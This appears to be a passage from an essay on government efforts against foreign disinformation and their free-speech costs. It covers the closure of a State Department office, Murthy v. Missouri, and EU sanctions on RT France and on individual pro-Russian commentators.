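Rubio defended closing the State Department office, saying it had spent millions of dollars to silence Americans. The office was supposed to deal with foreign propaganda, but its predecessor had funded the Global Disinformation Index, which also rated American news sites for advertisers. Two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued in 2023, arguing that the government was helping to drive away their advertisers. In a separate case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several social media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to delete posts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the pressure was unlawful.

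Defenders of such work reply that exposing a hidden foreign operator silences nobody and gives readers information they would want. This is persuasive when an agency publishes its findings, as American agencies did in 2024. The argument is weaker when officials privately ask a platform to remove something, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse. The objection is a good reason to restrict such requests and make them public, but not to stop telling voters which videos come from Russia.

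The dispute now involves the US government, which in December 2025 barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, and Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index.

European measures restrict speech more directly. RT France challenged the EU's ban, but the EU's General Court upheld it in July 2022, partly because the measure was temporary. That argument has weakened as the EU has kept renewing the ban.

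The hardest cases are individual commentators. The EU's December 2025 list includes Dougan, the former Swiss army colonel Jacques Baud and the French businessman Xavier Moreau. Two days later, some members of the European Parliament wrote to the EU's leaders about the listings. Kallas (2026), the EU's foreign policy chief, replied by pointing to the "industrial scale" of Russian manipulation through social and traditional media.

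The Council of the EU cites fake news sites and deepfakes in its published reasons for listing Dougan. For Baud, it cites appearances on pro-Russian programmes and conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Ukraine arranged its own invasion to join NATO. It does not accuse Baud of hiding his identity or taking orders from Moscow. The invasion claim is absurd, but making it under one's own name is not an influence operation in the way that Dougan's fake newspapers are.
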